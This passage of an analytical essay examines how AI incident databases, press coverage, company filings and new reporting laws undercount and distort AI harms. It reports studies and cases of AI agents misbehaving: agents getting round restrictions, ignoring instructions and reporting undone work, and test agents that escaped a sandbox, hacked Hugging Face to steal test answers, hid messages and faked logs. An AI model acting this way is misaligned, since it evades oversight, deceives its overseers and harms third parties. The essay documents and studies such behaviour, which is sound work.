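Counting incidents by the date they happened avoids some of this, but the totals for past years then keep changing. Of the entries numbered 1471 to 1592, which the AIID added between May and July 2026, only about a third describe events from those three months. At least 37 are dated 2025. The AI Index had already published its figure of 362 incidents for that year, and 37 more would raise it by about 10%. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the AIID continues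 to update data for earlier years.

### How others have used the counts

The TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reported that AIID incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and passed the 2024 total within the first ten months of 2025. Starting from 2022 is a problem because the AIID took in fewer reports that year, which *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributed to a limitation in data collection, not a real decline in incidents.

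Growth of 50% a year for two years multiplies a count by 2.25. If the 2022 figure was missing a fifth of the incidents that the AIID would have recorded in a normal year, the corrected count grew by a factor of 2.25 × 0.8 = 1.8, or about 34% a year. Editors may have filled some of the gap since then, and nobody has published the size of the original shortfall, so the correction could be smaller or larger, but the count would probably still have risen.

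In Booth's TIME article, Atherton cautioned that the increase partly reflects closer media scrutiny, that journalists cover only some incidents, and that contributors submit only some of those. Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT FutureTech, added that the AIID combines very different technologies without a comprehensive structure, which makes patterns hard to see.

Mylius and colleagues built MIT's tracker of AIID reports. The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with expert reviewers. MIT says its classifier agrees with the experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. If so, labeling errors are a smaller problem than the selection of incidents, which no classifier can correct.

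The categories are more informative than the total. Reports of malicious use have risen eightfold since 2022, more than any other category, so a general rise in interest in AI cannot be the whole explanation. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025 even as the total rose. Growing interest in AI would have raised these too. Either these harms became less common or journalists and contributors lost interest in them, and the counts alone cannot show which.

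The OECD analysed its own data in *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026). According to a secondary summary, monthly incidents rose from 92 to 324 between 2022 and 2025. The paper sorts the reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Some shares increased, some declined, and others fluctuated.

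A theme's share of incidents can fall even as its number of incidents grows. If a theme fell from 20% to 10% of the total while the total rose from 92 to 324 a month, its incidents would still increase from about 18 to 32 a month. The shares are a reasonable guide to how the press divides its attention, and the OECD describes them as patterns in proportional media coverage.

AIM's site also notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Measuring the share helps correct for newspapers writing more about AI in general. However, the denominator counts news events, such as product launches and investments, rather than uses of AI systems. If 30 of 1,000 AI events in one month are incidents, and 60 of 3,000 in a later month, the share falls from 3% to 2% while reported incidents double.

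### An index for insurers

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* tries to account for how much AI is used. It aims for an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven, but the data it combines are so different that it can only compare growth, not estimate an actual rate.

The paper builds two indices, both set to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages four series: AIID incidents that involve generative or frontier AI, lawsuits over such systems, and disclosures by OpenAI and by Anthropic, such as the number of accounts banned or items reported to child protection authorities. The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, messages sent to ChatGPT, the volume of text and other data that models process, and companies' spending on access to models, which counts double. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. The ratio of incidents to usage was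 therefore 0.196, a fall of about 80% since 2023.

The paper takes this as a sign that frontier AI is becoming more reliable per use, but calls the conclusion "directional but not definitive". When the analysis leaves out any one series, the 2025 ratio is still only 11% to 31% of its 2023 level, so the decline does not depend on any single series. The ratio also falls when any two series are left out, unless those two are the AIID and the lawsuits. That leaves only company disclosures, which have very little data for 2023.

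The greatest weakness, which these checks do not address, is that dividing a recorded count by exposure does not separate the harm rate from the reporting probability. The count is the product of all three. In the AIID part of the comparison, relevant incidents roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025 while companies' spending on models grew 25-fold, so the ratio of incidents to spending fell to 8.7% of its starting value. That drop could reflect less harm per dollar spent, a smaller share of harms reaching the AIID, or both.

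The share of failures that get recorded could plausibly fall a lot. If companies spent 25 times as much on chatbots, newspapers would not print 25 times as many stories about chatbot errors, and the AIID's volunteers and editors could hardly process that many. When use grows this quickly, recorded incidents per use will therefore decline sharply in any database with limited capacity, even if the technology has not become safer.

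One of the paper's comparisons uses only OpenAI's figures. Between 2024 and 2025, the company's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of actions and reports to messages fell by 12.5%. The comparison covers only one year, and the number of actions may have risen because OpenAI invested more in detection. Still, the decline is much smaller than in the comparisons that use press reports.

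The paper also acknowledges that it has only three yearly data points, that its incident index mixes actual harm with thwarted misuse and unproven legal claims, and that most of its usage data concern consumers, although insurers mainly want to know about businesses. Insurers also could not use a falling ratio to estimate the size of the largest losses. They could treat the index as one reason to expect claims to grow more slowly than use, but they could not use it to set a price.

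### When comparing years works

Despite these faults, the news covers more kinds of AI harm than any other public source. Authoritative records exist for a few kinds, such as vehicle crashes. Surveys can measure some widespread harms, but only if researchers already know what to ask about. Atherton told TIME that, for now, news remains one of the best public sources.

Mengesha and colleagues use the databases' counts as a lower bound on their estimates of harm. This is useful for checking claims that a harm hardly ever happens, but it has little effect on most of their results because recorded harms are usually far below the estimated total. Lower bounds from two different years also can't establish a trend. Five recorded cases in one year and ten in the next are compatible with a fall from 1,000 actual cases to 500.

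They defend comparing periods on the grounds that stable biases cancel, provided the method of measurement stays fixed. AIM has not met this condition. Before November 2024 it classified articles with older machine-learning techniques, and the OECD has been reprocessing the earlier entries with the new method. Until that work is complete, any difference between 2023 and 2025 will partly reflect the difference between the two methods. The categories also seem to have changed since then. The published method sorts events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, but the explanation attached to an OECD entry from mid-2026 also refers to "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use". If articles that once counted as incidents now go into one of these categories, the incident count will drop even if incidents are as frequent as before.

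Cancellation also fails when the method stays the same but other conditions change, as when a prolific contributor leaves the AIID, an editor spends a month on one country, or follow-up stories accumulate in AIM. A comparison is safer if it covers one narrow type of event, uses the same search for both periods, dates each case by when it happened, and removes duplicates. Waiting until editors have mostly finished adding older cases also helps.

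Searches this careful usually leave very few cases. Mengesha and colleagues' search of AIM for chatbots and self-harm left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. If the two years were equally dangerous and the four cases were split between them at random, the second year would have at least three about 31% of the time. The AIID's totals of 233 and 362 differ far too much for chance to be a likely explanation, but they are affected by all the changes in attention and editing that the narrower search was meant to remove.

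## Which harms the press covers and which it misses

Removing duplicates and correcting dates would improve the AIID and AIM, but it would not add harms that no journalist wrote about. Journalists' choices about what to cover are easiest to study for deaths, because public health agencies count deaths whether or not newspapers report them.

### Deaths in the statistics and in the news

In 1979 Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared newspaper reports of different causes of death with the number of people who died of each. *Charting Death* quotes their main result, that diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicide, but newspapers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on disease. Homicide therefore produced about 3,000 times as many articles per death. Those articles were also more than twice as long.

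American news coverage is still out of proportion to what people die from. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) covers 15 causes that accounted for 76% of American deaths in 2023, and compares each cause's share of those deaths with its share of coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. Terrorism killed 16 people in the United States that year, but its share of the New York Times' coverage was over 18,000 times its share of deaths, which works out at about 12% of the paper's coverage of the 15 causes. Coverage was very similar across the three outlets despite their different politics.

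Editors have an understandable reason to give heart disease little coverage, since almost 2,000 Americans die of it every day and tomorrow's story would be the same as today's. Research by Calvin Isch, described in CSSLab's *Mortality risks blog*, also found that the press amplifies sensational risks and neglects chronic disease. His study, as cited by Our World in Data, found that changes in death rates explain only a tiny fraction of the changes in coverage, which is more troubling for anyone who treats news as data. If AI coverage works the same way, a surge of stories about one kind of AI failure is poor evidence that the failure has become more common.

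Many people draw that conclusion anyway. In 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said there was more crime than a year earlier, although crime rates fell a great deal over the period. People also misjudge how common dangers are. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) reports experiments in which participants overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones.

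AI incident databases correct for part of this distortion by merging articles about the same event, so a robotaxi crash with 50 articles should count no more than an event with one. Merging can't correct for common harms that, like most heart attacks, get no article. Most kinds of AI harm also have no official count like the one for deaths, so nobody can calculate how far the coverage departs from reality.

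### AI risks in six countries' news

Researchers can still measure which AI risks the press prefers to write about. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They found the articles by searching a worldwide news index for 40 AI-related terms.

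GPT-4o picked out the articles that described effects of AI and summarised each negative effect, which gave 36,793 effects from 12,385 articles. It then assigned each effect to one of seven kinds of risk, using a classification from MIT. The researchers had sorted 300 of the effects by hand, and the model scored 0.90 out of 1 when compared with their sorting, on a measure that penalises both missed cases and wrong matches.

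The table gives the share of each country's articles that mention four of the seven kinds. One article can mention several.

| | Jobs, inequality and environment | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
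| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

The differences between countries are unlikely to be due to chance, except in coverage of privacy and security. Someone who learned about AI from South African news would probably rank economic harm first, while a reader in Britain or Australia would rank malicious use first. But the sample covers only part of each country's press. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles on their final list, because the others had disappeared or required payment or registration. They also left out articles in languages other than English, which matters a great deal in India and South Africa.

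The press covered "human-computer interaction" risks least, in 9.3% of articles. These risks include relying too much on AI and losing the ability to decide for oneself. The share is probably higher now, because the sample ends in the month when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and doesn't include the later wave of stories about chatbots and suicide.

Of the 7,893 American articles, those from right-wing outlets were the most likely to cover malicious use (43.1%) and the least likely to cover jobs, inequality and the environment (25.7%). Centre-right outlets covered the second category most often (40.2%), so the differences do not follow a steady trend from left to right. The right-wing group had only about 460 articles.

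A total for "discrimination" adds together very different stories. Right-wing outlets reported that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT might favour the left. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on police who arrested a heavily pregnant woman after facial recognition wrongly identified her as a carjacking suspect.

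These percentages describe articles about risks, and many of those articles report no event. A column predicting that AI will destroy jobs counts as much as a report that it has done so. Like the OECD's shares by theme, the percentages measure attention. They still matter for databases that rely on contributors, because contributors who mostly read the centre-left press would probably report a different mix of harms from those who read the right-wing press, even if both groups were equally diligent.

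### What 962 entries can be used for

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined all 962 incidents in the AIID as of March 2025 and the 4,743 articles attached to them. Members of the public were harmed in 39% of the incidents and users in 35%. The researchers warn that such figures describe only the database and cannot be generalized to all AI harms.

The number of articles attached to an incident is not a good measure of public interest either, because a single prolific contributor often submits most of them. One such contributor told the researchers that they stopped searching when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when they ran out of time.

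Richards and colleagues therefore use the database instead to study how people and institutions respond after a failure. They compare similar incidents that did and did not get a response. This comparison does not require a representative sample of all AI harms, but it does require that the database record responses reasonably evenly.

The incident database offers little evidence that knowing who was responsible leads to more accountability. In almost 45% of all incidents, one organisation had both developed and deployed the system, but these cases made up only 33% of the incidents with a recorded response. Incidents in which both the developer and the deployer were unknown made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with a response. Most of these involved deepfakes, and the responses came from victims, parents, schools and legislators. For example, students at a New Jersey high school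 allegedly circulated fake nude images of female classmates. Parents organised meetings, the police opened an investigation and legislators called for new laws, although investigators had not recovered any images.

These comparisons rest on small numbers, since only 48 incidents had a recorded response. The AIID meant "response" to refer to an official statement from the developer or deployer, but 97% of the reports that editors labelled as responses were something else. An editor who follows one controversy closely will also find more responses to it. The New Jersey case, which shows in detail how a community reacted to one incident, is more convincing than the percentages.

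### Harms to children that never become a story

Some harms are hard for journalists to report even when they want to. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* drew 1,143 of its 1,331 child-related incidents from AIM, and the rest from the AIID and a similar collection called AIAAIC. In about a third of the incidents, the main harm to the child was sexualisation or sexual exploitation, often through fake images. Such cases are easier to report because they have a date, an identifiable victim and evidence to show the police.

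Growing dependence on a chatbot has none of these, so the record probably undercounts slow harms, according to the paper. Its coding scheme included a category for desensitisation, in which a child gradually stops reacting to disturbing material, but the coders assigned no incidents to it.

Some slow harms do appear in the record. Addiction or compulsive use was the main harm in 79 incidents, more than any other psychological harm. Some of these cases probably entered the record because a lawsuit or a regulator's complaint turned years of compulsive use into an event with a date. If so, the count depends partly on how many families and officials take legal action.

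The paper gives reasons to think that harms to children are undercounted, but it does not measure the undercount. Researchers could measure it by surveying a representative sample of children and comparing their experiences with the recorded incidents. The current data contain no first-hand accounts from children, because every report comes through a journalist, litigant, regulator or company.

The same selection may affect the paper's conclusions about causes. The coders attributed 779 incidents to how people deployed, governed or used a system and only 196 to technical failures of the model, including 47 in which it made something up. The paper concludes that testing models is not enough to protect children, which is plausible. But a reporter can easily see that a company offered a chatbot to 13-year-olds and can rarely see a defect inside the model, so news reports would tend to describe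 problems with deployment even if technical faults were common. The coders also agreed only moderately about causes, and the paper treats those results as provisional.

### Car crashes as a check

Road vehicles are one of the few areas where a press-based record can be compared with an official one. Since June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The agency's first summary of driver-assistance crashes, from June 2022, listed 273 Tesla crashes over about ten months. Richards and colleagues examined AIID entries in which a large technology company had both developed and deployed the system and its users were harmed. Among these, they counted 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes.

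The 41 incidents come from the AIID's whole history up to March 2025, while the regulator's record covers only ten months. This difference favours the AIID, yet the official record still contains more than six times as many incidents.

The comparison does not show that the AIID misses five out of six serious crashes. The official total includes minor collisions that no newspaper would cover, and the AIID may well include most of the fatal ones. Some Tesla crashes may also be in other parts of the database, for example because they injured only a pedestrian, and one entry can describe several crashes. To find out which crashes the press misses, someone would have to match individual crashes between the two sources by date, place and severity.

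Neither record can show how dangerous the cars are without the number of miles they drove with the system switched on. An official report establishes only that the system was in use at the time of the crash or shortly before, not that it caused the crash. Even mandatory reporting depends on a company finding out about a crash. Teslas send data to the manufacturer automatically, whereas some other carmakers may hear of a crash only when a customer complains. Comparing their totals directly would therefore make Tesla look worse than it is.

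Crashes also leave damaged cars, insurance claims and police reports, which is more evidence than most AI harms leave. A biased hiring system that denies somebody a job leaves almost none, so the press is probably much less likely to report the harm than a crash with comparable consequences.

### Searching what users post

Researchers can look elsewhere for types of failure that journalists rarely cover. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for evidence of "scheming", which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers do not share. They also looked for behaviour that might precede it, such as ignoring instructions, getting round restrictions or reporting work that the system had not done. Such failures are often technical and seldom injure anyone, so they make unappealing news stories. The researchers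 also wanted a faster source, because an incident can take months to reach a database.

The search covered posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, expressed alarm or described suspicious behaviour, and contained an image or a link to a conversation. Software then narrowed these down in several steps.

| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
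| Posts that a fast language model considered possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

Two experts rated 52 posts to check the model's scoring. The model agreed with their combined judgement slightly more than the experts agreed with each other. This suggests the scoring was consistent, but it does not show that the posts were true, since the experts saw the same screenshots as the model.

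The total depends heavily on where the researchers set the threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the minimum for inclusion. That score means scheming-related behaviour seemed more likely than an ordinary error, but the evidence was partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful. A threshold of 6 would have left 182 incidents and a threshold of 7 only 30, and no incident scored 9.

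The study found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. Posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general 1.3-fold, so more talk about AI on X is unlikely to account for the whole rise. However, several companies released more capable agents during these months, and free software for running agents became popular. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they have no figure for how much people used agents, so they cannot tell whether agents misbehaved more often per use or people used them more.

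The study relies on users' judgement of what is worth posting instead of journalists' judgement of what is newsworthy. People on X are more likely than the general public to work in technology, so the study finds many cases involving coding agents and probably misses failures in hospitals, schools and government offices. Confidentiality may prevent employees from sharing conversations, and less experienced users may not notice a failure. Users can also leave out the instruction that produced a strange answer or fake a screenshot, and the excitement over Moltbook during the collection period led to some fake screenshots.

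Searching posts still relies partly on news reports. The study lists the disputed Amazon outage among its cases and repeats the Financial Times' account of Kiro's role, though it notes that the full details are not public. The researchers also acknowledge that the most serious harms they found, such as deleted databases, might result from poor understanding rather than hidden goals.

Even so, the study shows that many more reports of agents misbehaving exist than appear in the news-based databases. The researchers say the AIID contained only a small fraction of the incidents they found. Most of the harms were limited or easy to reverse, which helps explain why no newspaper wrote about them. Engineers can still learn from these incidents, for instance by testing whether their own agents get round the same kinds of restriction.

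### Risks missing from developers' lists

These biases make press reports a bad guide to which AI harms are most common. The biases matter much less when the reports are used to find risks missing from a list, because one real case is enough to show an omission. Two studies use incident databases to find such omissions.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examines how developers describe the risks of their own models. The researchers downloaded 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A model card is a page that documents a model and may include a section on its risks.

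Most developers had written nothing useful about risk. Only 64,116 cards had a section on it, and about 53,000 of those still contained the website's standard request to fill it in. After removing copies, the researchers had 2,672 cards with original text. They catalogued 2,863 risks from these cards and compared them with 967 risks from research frameworks and 869 incidents in the AIID.

Developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias and model limitations, which matched many recorded incidents. Researchers paid more attention to governance, social effects and threats to human agency, which accounted for fewer than 15% of incidents. Both groups wrote little about fraud and manipulation, although malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents. Rao and colleagues suggest that these harms are hard to foresee because they depend on what people decide to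 do with a model.

This gap may be smaller than it looks. GPT-4o assigned the incidents to categories, and when the researchers tested it on the 967 research risks, which people had already classified, its labels differed from theirs 17% of the time. The most common labels in those cases were malicious use and misinformation. The researchers say that many of these risks fit more than one category, but if GPT-4o labelled incidents the same way, it would have made the neglected categories look larger than they are. Journalists also like stories with a villain and a victim, so fraud may make up a larger share of the AIID than of AI harm as a whole.

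Allaham and colleagues report that 71% of the papers behind MIT's list of risks mention malicious use. Some experts had certainly thought of fraud, but it is "neglected" in the sense that it gets a small share of the list's entries. Both can be true because a paper can mention malicious use once and then list a dozen other risks.

The case for adding fraud to a model card still holds despite these objections. Richards and colleagues found 44 incidents of attempted or successful scams, almost all using deepfakes. In one, scammers allegedly used fake images and messages from the actor Brad Pitt to take $850,000 from a French woman. A developer of image software can warn about such scams or consider a safeguard without knowing how common they are.

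### Risks missing from company filings

*Whose Risks Count?* makes a similar comparison with documents for investors. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and may face legal liability if they mislead. The study gathered 9,001 incidents from the AIID, AIM and AIAAIC and found 1,901 that involved a company with filings from both before and after the event. It used language models to sort the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk, then checked whether each company had mentioned the type of risk in its incident.

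In half of the cases, the company had not mentioned that kind of harm before the incident and did not mention it in its next filing. This share varied greatly between kinds of harm.

| Kind of harm | Incidents whose type of risk the company never mentioned |
|---|---|
| Systems that fail, make errors or come under attack | 33% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 42% |
| All 1,901 incidents | 50% |
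| Damage to public information, democracy or the distribution of power | 98% |

Two November 2024 incidents at Alphabet, Google's parent company, illustrate the difference. The study found a matching type of risk in Alphabet's filings after the Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but none after changes to Google's search results cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

A company may know about a risk and still omit it from its filings, because the law requires it to disclose only what matters to investors. Lost traffic at a Turkish news site may seriously harm press freedom without affecting Alphabet's profits. Even an incident that costs Amazon or Apple money may be too small for a company of that size to mention. The study gives the same explanation, and argues that fines and other penalties would lead companies to disclose more harms by making those harms expensive.

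A matching warning is weak evidence of foresight, because almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI. Tesla had the best record among the large companies. It had warned in advance about the relevant type of risk for 93% of its incidents, mainly because its filings already discussed driver-assistance accidents. OpenAI has more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet, but it is missing because it did not file such reports.

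Disclosure has improved. The share of incidents whose risk the company never mentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But there is little sign that companies learned from press reports of their own failures. When a company had not mentioned a type of risk before an incident, it mentioned that risk by its next filing in only 9% of cases. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led to new wording about the specific technology, product or harm. Instead, companies began to mention many types of risk at around the same time, after the release of ChatGPT.

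Fraud was a partial exception. In 25% of cases where a company had not already warned about it, the company did so by its next filing. These incidents often involve outsiders misusing a company's system, for instance to run deepfake advertisements on Facebook. The victims lose the money, and American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post, so a company can know about such scams for years before they become a financial risk it must report.

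## Laws that require companies to report incidents

Investor rules require a company to disclose an AI harm only if it could matter to the company's finances. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require AI companies to report some incidents to a government even if the harm doesn't affect their finances. These reports would come from the companies that hold the logs, which journalists rarely see. But the laws cover few of the failures that reach the news, and the public will see almost none of what companies report.

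### Who has to report what

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents under two separate articles. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. The Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. This definition is similar to the OECD's but requires more severe harm.

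The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* apply to "frontier models", meaning foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Both laws require reports of a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
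- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as an autonomous cyberattack;
- developers or users lose control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

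| | EU, Article 55 | EU, Article 73 | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread or disruptive incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
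| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What the public sees | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028 |
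| Start | August 2025 | August 2026 on paper, probably December 2027 in practice | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The 24-hour reports go to the police or another suitable authority. New York's 72-hour deadline starts running when a developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred, so a company cannot delay it by prolonging its investigation. The new office can write rules requiring more information after an incident, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also passed a reporting law, one of three that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.

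Amendments to the EU's AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Obligations for general-purpose models had already applied since 2 August 2025, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes, and ComplexDiscovery reported that the amendments left the AI Office's full enforcement role on schedule for August 2026. The amendments delayed the rules for high-risk systems in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The duty to report incidents is in Article 73, which belongs to a different chapter, so its own date does not seem to have moved. But the delayed sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, and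 until those apply, the duty to report probably binds hardly anyone.

The amendments also put the AI Office in charge of products that companies build on their own general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the office will receive serious incident reports as part of this role.

California's first yearly summary is due in January 2027. Cal OES must send it to the Legislature and the Governor, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. SB 53 does not expressly require the office to publish the summary, though it will probably become public because it goes to the Legislature. The individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. They need to contain only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Such a report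 could help to show that a failure can happen, but it would reveal little about why failures happen or how often, because it need not include the cause or how much people used the model.

### Would the familiar cases count?

No company would have to report the invented citations in *Mata*. The state laws don't cover them because they injured nobody. The EU Act treats AI that helps judges research the law as high-risk, but Schwartz was a lawyer using a general chatbot. His client's weak brief was also not a serious incident under the Act.

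Amazon would not have to report the disputed outage either. The 13-hour interruption to a tool for tracking cloud costs caused far less than $1 billion in damage and did not irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure. It also happened in China. So the laws would not have produced a record that could settle what Kiro did.

It is less clear whether companies must report a death that follows conversations with a chatbot. In California and New York, they must report a single death only if it results from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control. Neither law defines "loss of control", but legislators probably did not mean it to include a chatbot giving a suicidal teenager a terrible answer. The duty to alert the police within 24 hours also applies only to critical safety incidents, so it would not have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account.

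The EU definition is broader because it includes deaths that an AI system led to indirectly. If a ChatGPT user in Belgium died today in circumstances like Adam Raine's, OpenAI might have to inform the AI Office. But OpenAI would first have to accept that ChatGPT had led to the death, which it disputes in court in Raine's case. A small company that built a companion app on a less powerful model might have no duty under Article 55.

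### The first real test

A security breach in July 2026 showed how narrow the state laws are. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking skills in an environment without internet access, with some safeguards switched off. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

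Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably did not have to report this in any of the three states. Three of the four categories require kinds of actual harm that had not occurred. The fourth requires deception, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. It also requires a materially higher catastrophic risk, which they thought was the hardest condition to meet. They object that a company may need to investigate before it knows whether these conditions hold, even though reports are meant to reveal such information.

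Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES official, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. Later that month METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an investigation which found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The evidence of deception is now much stronger than when Snow spoke, but it does not establish whether catastrophic risk had increased. Cal OES has since said that SB 53 is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

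The public learned about the breach because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it and OpenAI gave investigators access. OpenAI restricted what the investigators could examine, and they agreed not to look into how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53.

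### Which filters the laws remove

The laws address disclosure more than the other five filters between a harm and a database entry. A covered company that knows of a reportable incident must now report it to the government. The laws also help with recording, because Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to track and document serious incidents.

Reporting laws make incidents only slightly easier to detect and to trace to a particular model. A company won't report an incident if it hasn't noticed it or doesn't realise that its model was involved. KQED reports that Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

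Reporting laws help only governments learn of more incidents. Companies send their reports to a designated office, and the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's incident monitor cannot collect them because they are confidential. The state laws also cover a far narrower range of incidents than either database.

Even perfect disclosure would have a limited effect on its own. If each of the six filters let through half of the cases, removing the disclosure filter would raise the share of harms recorded only from 1 in 64 to 1 in 32.

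The laws will also make trends harder to interpret at first, because reports will rise when companies must start filing them, even if harm does not. After that, a stable definition would make yearly counts easier to compare than counts of news reports. But California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, and any change could alter which companies report.

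### Why companies do not volunteer

McGregor, who founded the AIID, had hoped that companies and governments would build and share their own incident collections. In June 2026 he explained that companies mostly had not done so, because such records could help people sue them. Anyone who sues for damages has to establish a harm, and a court can order a company to hand over its records of the harms its products cause. Companies therefore have a strong reason not to document failures, even though their engineers are best placed to explain them.

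McGregor points to a March 2026 verdict that held Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. He notes that companies still collect complaints, bug reports and reports of flaws in their models, which serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without the label "harm".

Evidence from medicine supports him. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Wei and Heim, cites a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in court. Nobody has measured the effect among AI companies, though, and fear of lawsuits does not always stop them from disclosing incidents. Anthropic disclosed the spying campaign, and OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked another company.

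McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could make products safer, but it would not give outsiders the record they need, and a grieving family might find it harder to learn what a company knew.

McGregor advises governments to begin with AI security incidents. Governments already run systems for sharing software vulnerabilities, and companies generally accept that these help everyone. Collecting evidence that powerful companies have harmed people is politically harder. A government could hire staff and develop procedures for security incidents, then extend the system to other harms. He also wants governments to label the data as security data, so that nobody mistakes it for a record of all AI incidents.

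The plan is realistic, but it would postpone reporting of most of the harms that make people worry about chatbots. A system for reporting security incidents would cover the Hugging Face breach but not suicides or false citations. Security practices may also be poorly suited to safety problems. Wei and Heim point out that publishing a vulnerability can help attackers, whereas companies need to share information about safety hazards to learn from them.

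### Two bills in Congress

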